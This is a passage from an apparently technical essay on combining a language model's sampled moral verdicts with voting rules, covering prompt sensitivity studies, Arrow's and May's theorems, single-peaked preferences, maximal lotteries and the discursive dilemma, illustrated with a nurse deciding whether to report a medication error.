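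Pooling samples from different prompts makes them more divided. On unaltered dilemmas, 35% of verdicts changed across three prompts (verdict first, explanation first, and instructions moved to the system message), compared with 8% across identical runs. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the prompt experiment used equal numbers of four verdict types and so had a larger share of fragile verdicts than the full set. Even so, the rules will probably disagree more often than the table shows if an experimenter varies the prompt to cancel its biases.

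### Reasoning modes and schools of thought

Newer models seem about as steady. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times with reasoning off or minimal and three times with it on. For each model in each mode, the three yes/no verdicts differed on 0 to 7 scenarios. But three of the models ran at temperature 0, which suppresses most variation, and three samples would miss many minority verdicts.

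Turning on reasoning changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. These differences are hard to interpret because Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer and Qwen used 2,639. The ethical theory a model named as its basis changed more often, on 9 to 19% of scenarios.

The models disagreed mostly on 21 scenarios, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, or torturing a suspect to find a bomb. Of the ten pairs that the five models form, an average of 5.4 agreed on these scenarios without reasoning and 6.7 with it. Madur calls the improvement suggestive, since it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. On four of the other 79 scenarios, the models were unanimous without reasoning but disagreed with it. Pooling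 votes from different models would thus split the vote on about a fifth of the 100 scenarios. But each question had only two possible answers, so all the rules that count rankings would pick the same one, barring ties.

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports much higher rates of inconsistency, up to 78%, but on a different measure. The researchers asked three small models about four scenarios, such as whether to tell a mother with dementia that her husband is dead. For each scenario they wrote three prompts in the language of duty, three in the language of outcomes and three in the language of character. AI agents and human annotators translated the replies into formal logic, and the researchers checked each pair of replies within the same school of thought (duty, outcomes or character) for contradictions.

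The paper's tables show contradictions in 9 of 36 pairs for duty-based prompts, 7 of 36 for utilitarian ones and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics. The paper reports averages of 22% for utilitarian prompts and 14% for virtue ethics, but its rows give 19% and 8%. The 78% figure comes from one scenario, the mother with dementia, in which 7 of the 9 pairs showed contradictions under duty-based prompts.

Contradictions in this sense are often differences in reasoning rather than verdict. In one printed example, two replies count as inconsistent because one bases moral correctness on motivations and consequences, while the other bases it on an obligation to weigh honesty against harm. The prompts also differ in substance. One says that lying to the mother violates a duty and asks whether this is morally correct, and another asks the same about telling her the truth, so a model could sensibly answer them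 differently. The study suggests that one school of thought can produce conflicting reasons, but it can't show how often sampled verdicts differ.

### Direct comparisons of rules

Sakai and colleagues compared two rules on the same samples, although their questions were factual. They had a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer 12,032 multiple-choice exam questions 128 times each at a temperature of 1.5. They divided each question's samples into 16 groups of eight and took the most common answer in each group as its vote. One of the rules, majority voting, counted those 16 votes.

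Under the alternative, *delegation*, a group keeps more of its vote if its eight samples agree and passes the rest to groups whose written reasoning resembles its own. Those groups keep some of what they receive and pass on the rest, until all the weight has settled on an answer.

Suppose that $k$ groups favour the leading answer A, $m$ favour B, and $n = k + m$. If all the groups on each side behave alike, delegation overturns the majority exactly when

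$$n\,(r_A\lambda_A - r_B\lambda_B) > k - m.$$

Here $r$ is the amount of its vote that a group passes on, divided by the amount it keeps, and $\lambda$ is the share of the passed-on weight that goes to the other side. The left-hand side measures how much more weight moves out of the majority than into it, and the right-hand side is the majority's lead.

On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one, a lead of 4. The ten had used unrelated arguments and passed 53% of their spare weight to the other side. The six had used similar arguments and passed 48% of theirs back. Both sides kept only about 30% of their votes. The left-hand side of the condition came to 5.4, which is more than the lead of 4, so delegation picked the right answer. The condition predicted the winner on 96.5% of the questions it could be applied to. It also guarantees that no pattern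 of delegation can overturn a 12 to 4 majority whose groups keep at least two thirds of their votes on average, which is similar to the guarantee for the Borda count.

On 8,099 questions, two thirds of the set, no answer had the support of 12 or more groups. Delegation alone was right on 366 of these divided questions and majority voting alone on 185. The rules therefore picked different answers on at least 551 questions, or 6.8% of the divided questions and 4.6% of the whole set. The true number must be somewhat higher, because this count leaves out questions on which both rules were wrong in different ways. The rate for moral verdicts may well be lower, because far fewer questions were divided in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data.

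Studies that report only accuracy give even less information about how often rules disagree. Zhao and colleagues found that instant runoff and plurality had nearly equal accuracy on the same rankings, but rules with equal accuracy can still pick different answers. If two rules are each right on 80% of the questions, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of them.

Rankings outside AI also suggest that the rules usually agree. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) assembled 7,582 sets of rankings from sports results, music charts and ratings of cities and universities. To compare them fairly, the paper drew smaller elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters. Most of these had a Condorcet winner, and the voting rules tested often returned the same winner, although some kinds of data behaved differently.

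About half of their datasets record one ranking at different times, such as the weekly list of the top 100 tennis players. These datasets resemble repeated samples from one model more than political elections do. But this week's tennis ranking depends heavily on last week's, whereas separate runs of a model are independent, so the votes in these datasets may agree unusually closely.

The rules can disagree more in political elections. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, Kurt Wright had the most first-choice votes, Bob Kiss won the instant runoff, and Andy Montroll would have beaten either of them head to head.

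### Errors in the ballots

The same rule can also give a different verdict if the rankings contain mistakes. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, worked with a non-profit organisation that decides which charity should get each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 pairwise choices. The researchers trained a model of each person, which predicted about 90% of choices correctly, and used the models' predicted rankings as votes. They asked which voting rules would give the same result with the predicted rankings as with the true ones.

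They assumed that each predicted ranking varies around that person's true ranking, and that a prediction's probability falls by a constant factor for every pair it puts in the wrong order. Neighbouring options are therefore more likely to swap places than distant ones. They proved that if two options are far enough apart in average Borda score, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. This guarantee does not extend to rules that follow a consistent set of pairwise majorities, including Copeland and ranked pairs. Under those rules, errors can probably reverse a pair even when the margins are substantial.

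Ranking errors can change the Condorcet winner, as a version of the nurse's case shows. Suppose the true rankings are T, R, S in 53% of samples and R, S, T in 47%, so T is the Condorcet winner. Suppose also that errors swap neighbours 10% of the time and options two places apart 2% of the time. T keeps only 90% of its 53% against R, because the two are neighbours there, and gains only 2% of the other 47%, where R is two places above it. T's support falls to about 49%, and R becomes the Condorcet winner. The Borda count picks R with or without the errors.

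This robustness is useful when a model's written rankings don't match its reasoning, as in the funeral example. But it doesn't make R the better verdict. The Borda count was unaffected here because it had already ignored T's narrow majority. The proof also works best for long lists like the food bank's, with hundreds of recipients. With three options and 90% accuracy, its bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

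### A test on sampled moral verdicts

A direct test would collect every type of ballot on the same dilemmas, each with three fixed options. For each dilemma, 100 runs could give a single verdict, 100 could state probabilities, 100 could rank the options, and 300 could compare pairs, with 50 runs for each pair in each order. The prompts for the other ballots should also rotate the order of the options. For 600 dilemmas, this would take 360,000 calls per model.

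The researchers should first apply plurality, the Borda count, instant runoff and the pairwise rules to the same 100 rankings, so that any disagreement comes from the counting. Comparing those winners with the ones from single verdicts, stated probabilities and separate pairwise choices would then show how much disagreement the form of the question adds. They also need a second batch of samples, because chance can change the winner of a close vote. If plurality and the Borda count pick different verdicts on 5% of dilemmas, but plurality's own verdict changes on 4% when the samples are redrawn, most of the apparent difference between the rules may be noise.

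A study should split its results by how divided the samples are, for example into dilemmas where the top verdict has less than half of the samples, between half and two thirds, and more than two thirds. A random selection of dilemmas would use most of its calls on the last group, where two rules that count the same rankings can hardly differ. A better design would collect only single verdicts in a first round, choose 200 dilemmas from each group, and then weight the groups by how common they are to estimate the overall rate.

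The disagreement rate needs a confidence interval based on the number of dilemmas, because sampling more verdicts on the same dilemma doesn't increase that number. If two rules differed on 40 of 200 closely divided dilemmas (20%), the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 26%. That is precise enough for a hospital to judge whether its ethics committee should choose the rule.

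## What Arrow's theorem implies for a single verdict

An ethics committee could choose a voting rule by listing the properties a good rule should have and looking for a rule with all of them. For two options, this leads to majority rule. But Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options has five properties that each seem modest, so the committee has to give one up. For a model's sampled verdicts, the best one to give up is usually the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how the ballots rank those two.

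### Two options and unequal mistakes

May's theorem shows that simple majority is the only rule for votes between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must accept every possible combination of votes, treat all ballots alike (*anonymity*), treat both options alike so that reversing every vote reverses the result (*neutrality*), and let added support break a tie (*positive responsiveness*).

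Suppose we have 100 sampled verdicts on whether it would be wrong for the nurse to say nothing. Anonymity means that only the number of "wrong" votes matters. Reversing every vote leaves a 50–50 split unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. Positive responsiveness then makes "wrong" win with 51 votes or more, and neutrality sets the same threshold for "not wrong".

Neutrality is the doubtful condition for moral verdicts, because one mistake may be much worse than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that violating neutrality can be justified when one option is presumed correct, such as innocence in a jury trial. A hospital might similarly presume that silence about a medication error is wrong. Suppose it considers wrongly permitting silence ten times as bad as wrongly forbidding it. If silence is wrong with probability $p$, permitting it has an expected loss of $10p$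 and forbidding it $1-p$, so the hospital should forbid silence whenever $p$ is above $1/11$, or about 9%.

The number of "wrong" votes needed to forbid silence depends on what a sample represents. If the share of "wrong" votes is the model's credence, ten out of 100 are enough. If the samples are independent attempts that are each right 60% of the time, ten "wrong" votes out of 100 are strong evidence that silence is acceptable. Starting from even odds, the hospital should then forbid silence only if there are at least 48 "wrong" votes. Treating one error as ten times worse than the other therefore moves the threshold by 41 votes if the share is a credence, but by only three if the samples are independent attempts.

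May's theorem also covers just one question at a time, so it doesn't ensure that majority answers to several linked yes/no questions fit together.

### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow's theorem applies when there are at least three options and each ballot ranks them, possibly with ties. A rule turns every profile into a collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states the conditions in their modern form:

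- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible profile of rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every ballot ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no ballot whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the other ballots contain.
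- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if every ballot ranks $x$ and $y$ the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of $x$ and $y$ is the same in both.

If $f$ is the rule and $P|_{\{x,y\}}$ is the part of profile $P$ that concerns only $x$ and $y$, independence requires that

$$P|_{\{x,y\}} = P'|_{\{x,y\}} \;\Rightarrow\; f(P)|_{\{x,y\}} = f(P')|_{\{x,y\}}.$$

No rule meets all five conditions. *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) includes a short proof that any rule meeting the four conditions other than non-dictatorship must have a dictator. The proof works for any number of ballots and options, but 100 samples and the nurse's three options are enough to illustrate it: report now (R), talk to the colleague first (T), or say nothing (S).

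Suppose every sample ranks S either first or last. The collective ranking must then also put S first or last, even if the samples are evenly split. Otherwise one other option, say R, would be level with S or above it, and another, say T, would be level with S or below it. Now suppose T is moved above R in every sample and S stays where it is. Each sample still ranks S the same way against R and T, so by independence the collective ranking still puts R at least level with S, and S at least level with T. R is therefore at least level with T. This contradicts weak Pareto, which requires T to be above R because every sample now ranks T above R.

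Next, suppose all 100 samples rank S last, so S also comes last collectively. We then move S to first place in one sample at a time. Once every sample ranks it first, S must come first collectively, so its collective position must change at some point, say at sample 58. Because each sample ranks S either first or last throughout, S must move directly from last place to first in the collective ranking.

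Sample 58 is the dictator. In any profile where it ranks R above T, we can put S first in samples 1 to 57, between R and T in sample 58, and last in samples 59 to 100, without changing how any sample ranks R against T. Every sample then ranks R against S as it did just before S jumped from last to first in the collective ranking, so R is collectively above S. Every sample ranks S against T as it did just after the jump, so S is collectively above T. R is therefore collectively above T, however the other 99 samples rank those two. The argument also works with R and T swapped, and a similar one covers the pairs that include S.

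### Which conditions suit samples

A rule that depends only on how many samples gave each ranking can't have a dictator, so it must break one of the other four conditions.

Arrow required an unrestricted domain because we usually choose a rule before we know what people prefer. An experimenter who writes one piece of code for thousands of dilemmas also chooses a rule before seeing the verdicts. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes change, the new collective ranking need not have any particular relation to the old one. This objection is weaker for samples, because two batches of 100 answers to one prompt are different profiles from the same model, and we would expect their results to be related.

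Arrow later defended social ordering by arguing that the result of a choice shouldn't depend on the path taken to it. In the nurse's cyclic profile, R beats T, T beats S, and S beats R. If a program compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, whoever chooses the first pair decides the verdict. The program will pick S if it starts with R and T, R if it starts with T and S, and T if it starts with R and S.

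A weaker condition, that only strict preferences must be transitive, would still prevent this. R could then tie with T and T with S even though R is above S. But Allan Gibbard showed that if the other conditions stay in place, any such rule gives a veto to every member of some group of voters. If the rule treats all samples alike, every sample has a veto, so a single dissenting sample would turn a 99 to 1 majority into a tie.

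Samples can agree on a ranking for incompatible reasons, which is an objection to weak Pareto even though the condition seems hard to reject. Suppose every sample ranks T above R. Half of them assume that the colleague is senior enough to correct the patient's chart alone, and the other half assume that the colleague is a trainee whom the hospital would dismiss. The colleague can't be both, so at least half of the samples have a false reason for their ranking. Social choice theorists call this spurious unanimity. The remedy is to state the colleague's position in the prompt, since no voting rule can supply that fact.

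Dictatorship is less objectionable among samples than among people, because it doesn't deprive anyone of a say. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 systems in which several language-model agents work together and found that dictatorship, where one agent decides, was the most common arrangement. However, when the samples are interchangeable, following one of them discards any information in the rest.

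The remaining condition is independence, which the Borda count violates. In the earlier profile, 40 samples rank the options R, T, S, 35 rank them S, T, R, and 25 rank them T, R, S. T wins with 125 points to R's 105 and S's 70. If 30 of the samples that put R first move S above T, R wins with 105 points to S's 100 and T's 95. Yet no sample has changed how it ranks R against T, and 60 of the 100 still put T higher.

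Whether this is a fault depends on whether those 30 changes are evidence about how R and T compare, and they plausibly are. A sample that ranks talking to the colleague below silence probably reflects a judgment that talking is much worse than reporting. If the samples are noisy estimates of one correct ranking, then under Young's model of such errors, comparisons with S are also evidence about R and T.

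The name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" makes Arrow's condition sound more obvious than it is. Gerry Mackie pointed out that the ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, so voters' opinions of him were relevant in the ordinary sense. Arrow's condition excludes opinions of both Lincoln and Nader. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls the condition unfortunate for ethical aggregation and argues that economists were wrong to treat the theorem as a disturbing paradox. The political scientist Iain McLean defends independence because voting rules without it are easy to manipulate, but ordinary samples from a language model are not strategic votes.

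Neutrality isn't one of Arrow's conditions, so dropping it doesn't help here as it did with two options. A rule could require 60 votes to rank silence above reporting and only 41 for the reverse, and still satisfy independence. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to cautious rules as well as even-handed ones.

### When a new option changes the ballots

Arrow's independence condition compares two sets of ballots on the same list of options. Many authors instead describe it as a condition about adding an option. Ecoffet and Lehman, for example, define it as requiring that if action A is chosen over action B, adding a new action should not cause B to be chosen. Arrow contributed to the confusion by illustrating his condition with a candidate who dies after the votes are in, although there the voters' preferences stay the same and only the list gets shorter.

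Adding an option also changes a language model's prompt, which may lead the model to rank the original options differently. Suppose 60 of 100 samples rank T above R when the prompt lists three options. The hospital then adds a fourth option, calling the regulator, and only 45 of 100 new samples rank T above R. Pairwise majority voting now favours R over T, even though it meets Arrow's independence condition. No voting rule can prevent this, because the ballots on R and T changed before the count.

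Such a change can be reasonable, since the mention of a regulator may suggest that the error is serious, which is a reason to report it. But the change might also come from the longer list itself, just as presentation order affects verdicts. As with near-duplicates, recounting without the new option tests the rule, and sampling again tests the model. The second test needs about 1,600 samples per prompt to reliably detect a shift of five percentage points.

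### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem implies that for every voting rule, some possible set of ballots exposes a violation of Arrow's conditions, but these ballots may be rare in practice. The theorem doesn't imply that majority preferences usually cycle. Wasson and colleagues found that pairwise majorities formed a consistent ranking in 36 of the 60 sets of moral choices they tested.

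Nor does it follow that all rules are equally bad. Counting broken conditions is a poor way to compare them, as some deliberately silly rules show:

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Social ordering |
| Borda count | Independence |
| Follow the first sample | Non-dictatorship |
| Return R, T, S whatever the samples say | Weak Pareto |
| Reverse the first sample's ranking | Weak Pareto |

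The last two rules break only one condition each, just as the Borda count does, but nobody would use them.

Serious rules can also pick different winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which plurality picks an option that loses to every other option in pairwise majority votes. In the nurse's case, this would happen if 34 samples ranked the options S, T, R, while 33 ranked them T, R, S and 33 ranked them R, T, S. Silence would win under plurality even though 66 of the 100 samples ranked it last. The Borda count never picks such an option, because an option that loses every pairwise vote gets less than half of the votes in each comparison, which makes its Borda score below average.

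### If the hospital needs only a winner

A hospital that wants one verdict could reply that it doesn't need a collective ranking. This removes the social ordering condition, but a similar conflict remains. Suppose a rule picks R from the cyclic profile, where 60 of 100 samples rank S above R. If T then moves to last place in every sample, the choice is between R and S, and the majority prefers S. Yet it seems that R should still win, because it has not fallen below any option in any sample. The same conflict arises if the rule picks T and S moves to last place (65 samples prefer R to T), or if it picks S and R moves to last place (75 prefer T to S). So a rule that picks a single winner here, and follows the majority when one of three options is last in every sample, will sometimes drop a winner that has lost no support.

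The hospital may also need a second choice. If the colleague has gone home, T is unavailable, and the rule has to choose between R and S. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, notes that results like Arrow's apply again if choices from different lists of options have to be reasonably consistent. A hospital that needs only one winner from one fixed list can avoid that requirement, but its verdict may then depend on how the samples rank options it doesn't choose.

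The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a related result about rules that always pick exactly one winner. If at least three options can win, then either the rule is a dictatorship or some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Samples under an ordinary prompt have no stake in the result, but the person who writes the prompts may have one and can influence all the ballots at once. In the Borda example, R won after 30 samples moved S above T. A prompt writer who wanted R to win could try to cause this shift by describing silence more sympathetically, while leaving the description of reporting unchanged. The hospital can limit this influence by having someone without a stake in the case set the options, wording and rule before any sampling.

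### Arrow's theorem inside one mind

Philosophers have applied Arrow's theorem to decisions by a single person, including the choice between scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there are many acceptable procedures for weighing these criteria. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter that ranks the theories. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable for this vote, the theorem implies that there is no acceptable procedure.

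Michael Morreau replied that an unrestricted domain makes no sense for some criteria, such as simplicity. If Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, that could not have been otherwise, so a rule doesn't need to work for the opposite simplicity ranking. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted this criticism but pointed out that many smaller domains also lead to impossibility. He also reports an example from the economist John Weymark, with two criteria and no ties, in which one criterion's ranking is fixed. A rule can then meet Arrow's other conditions, but among any three theories, a single criterion alone decides the ranking of at least one pair.

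Morreau's reply offers little help with samples drawn at a temperature above zero, because their rankings are not fixed in advance. Each sample can return any ranking to which the model gives some probability.

Okasha prefers to avoid Arrow's result by using more information than rankings contain, as Bayesians do when they multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. Jacob Stegenga objected that Kuhn's criteria, such as simplicity and accuracy, can seldom be compared in this way. *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014) agrees with Okasha that missing information causes the problem, but denies that it is missing from the rule's inputs. Samples from one prompt all assess the same thing, how good each option is, so it is easier to argue that their scores are comparable than to argue the same for simplicity and accuracy.

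### Options on one scale

One way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is available when the options lie on a single scale. The nurse's options, from mildest to most severe, are to say nothing, talk to the colleague, or report. A ranking is *single-peaked* on this scale if it places options lower the further they are from its favourite in either direction. With three options, this means only that the middle one doesn't come last. Four of the six rankings of three options are single-peaked, but only 16 of the 120 rankings of five are.

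Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if all the rankings are single-peaked on the same scale and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majorities never form a cycle. The winner is the median voter's favourite. With an even number of voters, ties can prevent a consistent ranking, but an experimenter can avoid this by drawing one more sample.

The median also makes the ballots easier to collect, because it needs only first choices. In the profile with 35 first choices for S, 25 for T and 40 for R, listed from mild to severe, the 50th and 51st samples both fall in T. The median is therefore T, whereas plurality picks R from the same ballots.

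The hospital can also build a presumption into the median by adding fixed "phantom" votes, a device Hervé Moulin introduced in 1980. With 21 phantom votes for reporting, R has 61 of 121 votes and becomes the median. This lets the hospital require more support for a mild response through a rule that others can inspect.

This approach requires the samples to fit the scale. A sample might instead rank talking to the colleague last because it gives the colleague time to hide the error. A few such samples do no harm. In the example, T still beats both rivals if it comes last in fewer than ten of the samples that start with S and fewer than 15 of those that start with R. The experimenter should collect some full rankings to check this before relying on first choices. Many moral choices also have no natural scale. For example, there is no obvious reason to place loyalty between fairness and physical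 care.

### Scores on a common scale

Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to collect scores instead of rankings, but at least some comparison between voters' scores has to be meaningful. Amartya Sen showed that the result still holds if each voter's scores have their own zero point and unit.

Suppose 60 samples score T at 7 and R at 6, while 40 score T at 2 and R at 9. The averages are 5.0 for T and 7.2 for R, so R wins. But if the second group's seven-point gap represents the same difference as a 0.7-point gap in the first, its scores on the first group's scale should be more like 5.3 for T and 6 for R. The averages become about 6.3 for T and 6.0 for R, so T wins. All the samples come from one model with one set of instructions, which makes a common scale more likely than it would be among people, but doesn't guarantee it.

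Variance voting, which rescales each voter's scores before adding them, doesn't need a common scale but breaks independence. Changing a voter's score for S changes the spread of that voter's scores, and so how much its preference between R and T counts. Ecoffet and Lehman also tried *Nash voting*, in which each moral theory gets a budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions. They suspect, but have not proved, that it satisfies their version of independence but violates the Pareto condition.

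Some weaker kinds of comparison are enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Okasha explains that each voter can have a separate unit if all the scores are non-negative and zero has a fixed meaning, because percentage gains and losses can then be compared across voters. Multiplying the scores for each option would work, because doubling all of one sample's scores would double every product and leave the order unchanged. But one score near zero could veto an option, as it can when an experimenter averages log-odds.

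Grades are another possibility. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes grading scientific theories as an answer to Okasha, and Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, also applies grades to that debate. Each sample could grade each of the nurse's options "required", "acceptable" or "wrong", and the option with the best median grade would win. The comparison between R and T would then depend only on their own grades. Each grade has to mean the same thing in every run, and ties will be frequent with only three grades. Asking about each option in a separate prompt would help, since a model that sees the whole list may grade the options relative to each other.

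### Requiring a larger majority

A hospital that wants to keep rankings can prevent cycles by requiring more than a bare majority. With $m$ options, it could count one option as beating another only if more than a share

$$\frac{m-1}{m}$$

of the samples rank it higher. In any loop of $k$ options, a consistent ranking can agree with at most $k-1$ of the $k$ comparisons. The average support around the loop is therefore at most $(k-1)/k$, which is never more than $(m-1)/m$, so the comparisons can't all exceed the threshold.

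For three options the threshold is two thirds, and in the nurse's cyclic profile only one of the three majorities (75 for T over S) exceeds it. The guarantee against cycles holds only if each sample gives a full ranking. If the model answers each pair in a separate prompt, all three majorities in a cycle could be 100%.

The rule often gives no verdict. In the profile where T is the Condorcet winner, T beats R by only 60 to 40 and S by 65 to 35, so neither majority is large enough to count. But an option with more than $(m-1)/m$ of the first places always wins, so the rule gives no verdict only on divided questions, which were a minority in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data. A hospital could send those cases to its ethics committee.

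A verdict under this rule can still go against a majority. Suppose 40 samples rank the options R, T, S, while 30 rank them T, S, R and 30 rank them S, R, T. R then beats T by 70 to 30, and T beats S by 70 to 30. A majority of 60 samples also ranks S (silence) above R, but that margin is too small to count as a defeat under this rule, so R is the only undefeated option.

### Letting chance decide

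*Random dictatorship* draws one ballot at random and follows it. Someone who asks a model once and acts on the answer is using this rule. If the model recommends R in 45% of runs, T in 40% and S in 15%, a single call picks them with those probabilities. Drawing 100 ballots and then choosing one at random gives the same probabilities but takes 100 calls instead of one.

Random dictatorship never picks an option that every ballot ranks below another, and nobody can gain by misreporting a preference. Gibbard proved in 1977 that with three or more options, no other lottery over the options has both properties. Zhao and colleagues, who call it the blind dictatorial method, list it as meeting the independence condition but not the majority or Condorcet criteria. In the profile with 40, 35 and 25 first choices, it picks silence 35% of the time, even though the other 65 samples all put silence last.

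A *maximal lottery* uses pairwise majorities instead. Let $m_{ab}$ be the number of samples that rank $a$ above $b$ minus the number that rank $b$ above $a$. The lottery gives each option $a$ a probability $p_a$ such that, for every option $b$,

$$\sum_a p_a\,m_{ab} \ge 0.$$

This means no single option beats the lottery on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it with certainty, so T always wins in the profile just mentioned. In the cyclic profile, the lottery picks R with probability 50%, T with 20% and S with 30%, the same mixture as Nash learning from human feedback. Listing an option twice doesn't change its total probability if every sample ranks the two versions next to each other.

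Either lottery can give two nurses in identical situations different advice. A hospital would find that hard to defend to a patient whose nurse was told to "say nothing". Ecoffet and Lehman also warn that voting by lottery has serious problems. But maximal lotteries use chance only when there is no Condorcet winner, which seems to be uncommon among sampled moral choices.

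## Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

A sampled chain of reasoning usually contains intermediate judgments as well as a verdict, and a hospital could vote on those judgments instead. Suppose the nurse once promised the colleague to discuss any mistake privately before reporting it, and the hospital asks the model whether reporting the error now would be wrong. All 30 sampled chains agree that an act is wrong exactly when it breaks a binding promise and no emergency excuses it. They disagree about whether those two premises are true here:

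| Chains | Breaks a binding promise | No emergency excuses it | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | true | true | true |
| 10 | true | false | false |
| 10 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true (20–10) | true (20–10) | false (20–10) |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each chain is consistent. Most chains accept the first premise, most accept the second, and all agree that an act is wrong if both are true, yet most conclude that reporting isn't wrong. This can happen because only ten chains accept both premises. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars, who noticed it in courts with several judges, call it the *doctrinal paradox*. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) illustrates it with *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a US Supreme Court case about an allegedly coerced confession.

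### A theorem about linked questions

Replacing majority voting with another way of counting doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, ask for a procedure that turns the voters' judgments into a collective set with three properties. The set must be complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the rest). They prove that no procedure can guarantee this and also meet three conditions:

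- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible profile in which each voter's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: as in May's theorem, the procedure treats all voters alike.
- *Systematicity*: the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem applies whenever two or more voters judge two independent propositions, the conjunction of the two, and the negation of that conjunction. In the nurse's case, "wrong" is equivalent to the conjunction of the two premises.

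The 30 chains show why it holds. Under anonymity and systematicity, acceptance can depend only on the number of votes a proposition gets, and a given number must have the same effect for every proposition. "Wrong" has 10 votes and "not wrong" has 20, so exactly one of those numbers must be enough for acceptance. If it is 20, the collective set accepts both premises and "not wrong". If it is 10, the set rejects both premises but accepts "wrong". Both sets are inconsistent. A similar profile exists for any number of chains above one.

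List and Pettit's theorem, unlike Arrow's, applies even when every question has only two answers. May's theorem doesn't help, because it covers one question at a time. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit treat adding options and linking propositions as two different ways of going beyond May's setting, and find that neither Arrow's theorem nor their own follows straightforwardly from the other.

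Rankings translate easily into judgments, because "reporting is better than talking" is a proposition that a chain can accept or reject. The nurse's earlier cycle then becomes a discursive dilemma, with transitivity in place of the rule about promises. Translating judgments into rankings is harder. An experimenter could treat each complete set of judgments as one option, but each chain would show only which option ranks first, not the order of the rest.

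Systematicity is stronger than Arrow's independence condition because it also requires the procedure to treat all propositions alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later theorems drop this extra requirement for some sets of propositions, and one of these theorems includes Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties as a special case.

### What each procedure returns

*Conclusion-based voting* counts only the verdicts, so it returns "not wrong" by 20 votes to 10. Wang and colleagues' self-consistency is one example. But it gives the hospital a verdict without a reason. Half of the 20 majority chains rest on the claim that the promise isn't binding, and the other half on the claim that an emergency excuses breaking it. If the nurse asks whether to keep the same promise next month, when there is no emergency, the vote gives no guidance.

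*Premise-based voting* takes a majority on each premise and lets the rule determine the verdict, so it returns "wrong". The hospital then has reasons that fit its verdict, but it has overruled 20 of the 30 chains. With more premises, it can overrule every chain. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise still has a two-to-one majority, so premise-based voting approves the sacrifice.

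It can also be unclear which judgments are the premises because, as List and Pettit point out, one person's premise can be another's conclusion. For example, a chain may express more confidence that the nurse did nothing wrong than about what makes a promise binding, and may infer from the verdict that this promise wasn't binding.

The wording of the moral rule also affects which voting method can be stricter. If an act is wrong only if it meets several conditions, premise-based voting is never more lenient than conclusion-based voting, because a majority that finds every condition met is also a majority for each one. If any one condition is enough to make the act wrong, premise-based voting is never stricter.

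A *distance-based* procedure doesn't separate premises from conclusions. It considers every consistent set of judgments and picks the one that differs least from the chains in total. If $J_i$ is the set of judgments in chain $i$ and $d(J, J_i)$ is the number of questions on which $J$ and $J_i$ differ, it picks the set $J$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(J, J_i).$$

The example has four consistent sets:

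| Collective judgments | Total distance from the 30 chains |
|---|---|
| Binding promise, no emergency, wrong | 40 |
| Binding promise, emergency, not wrong | 40 |
| No binding promise, no emergency, not wrong | 40 |
| No binding promise, emergency, not wrong | 50 |

The first three tie, and one more chain in any of the three groups would make that group's judgments win. The result also depends on how much weight each question gets. "Wrong" wins if a disagreement about the verdict counts slightly less than one about a premise, and "not wrong" wins if it counts slightly more, though the two possible reasons for "not wrong" still tie. Adding a second question that always has the same answer as "Is it wrong?" would double the verdict's weight, much as a duplicate option can change a Borda count.

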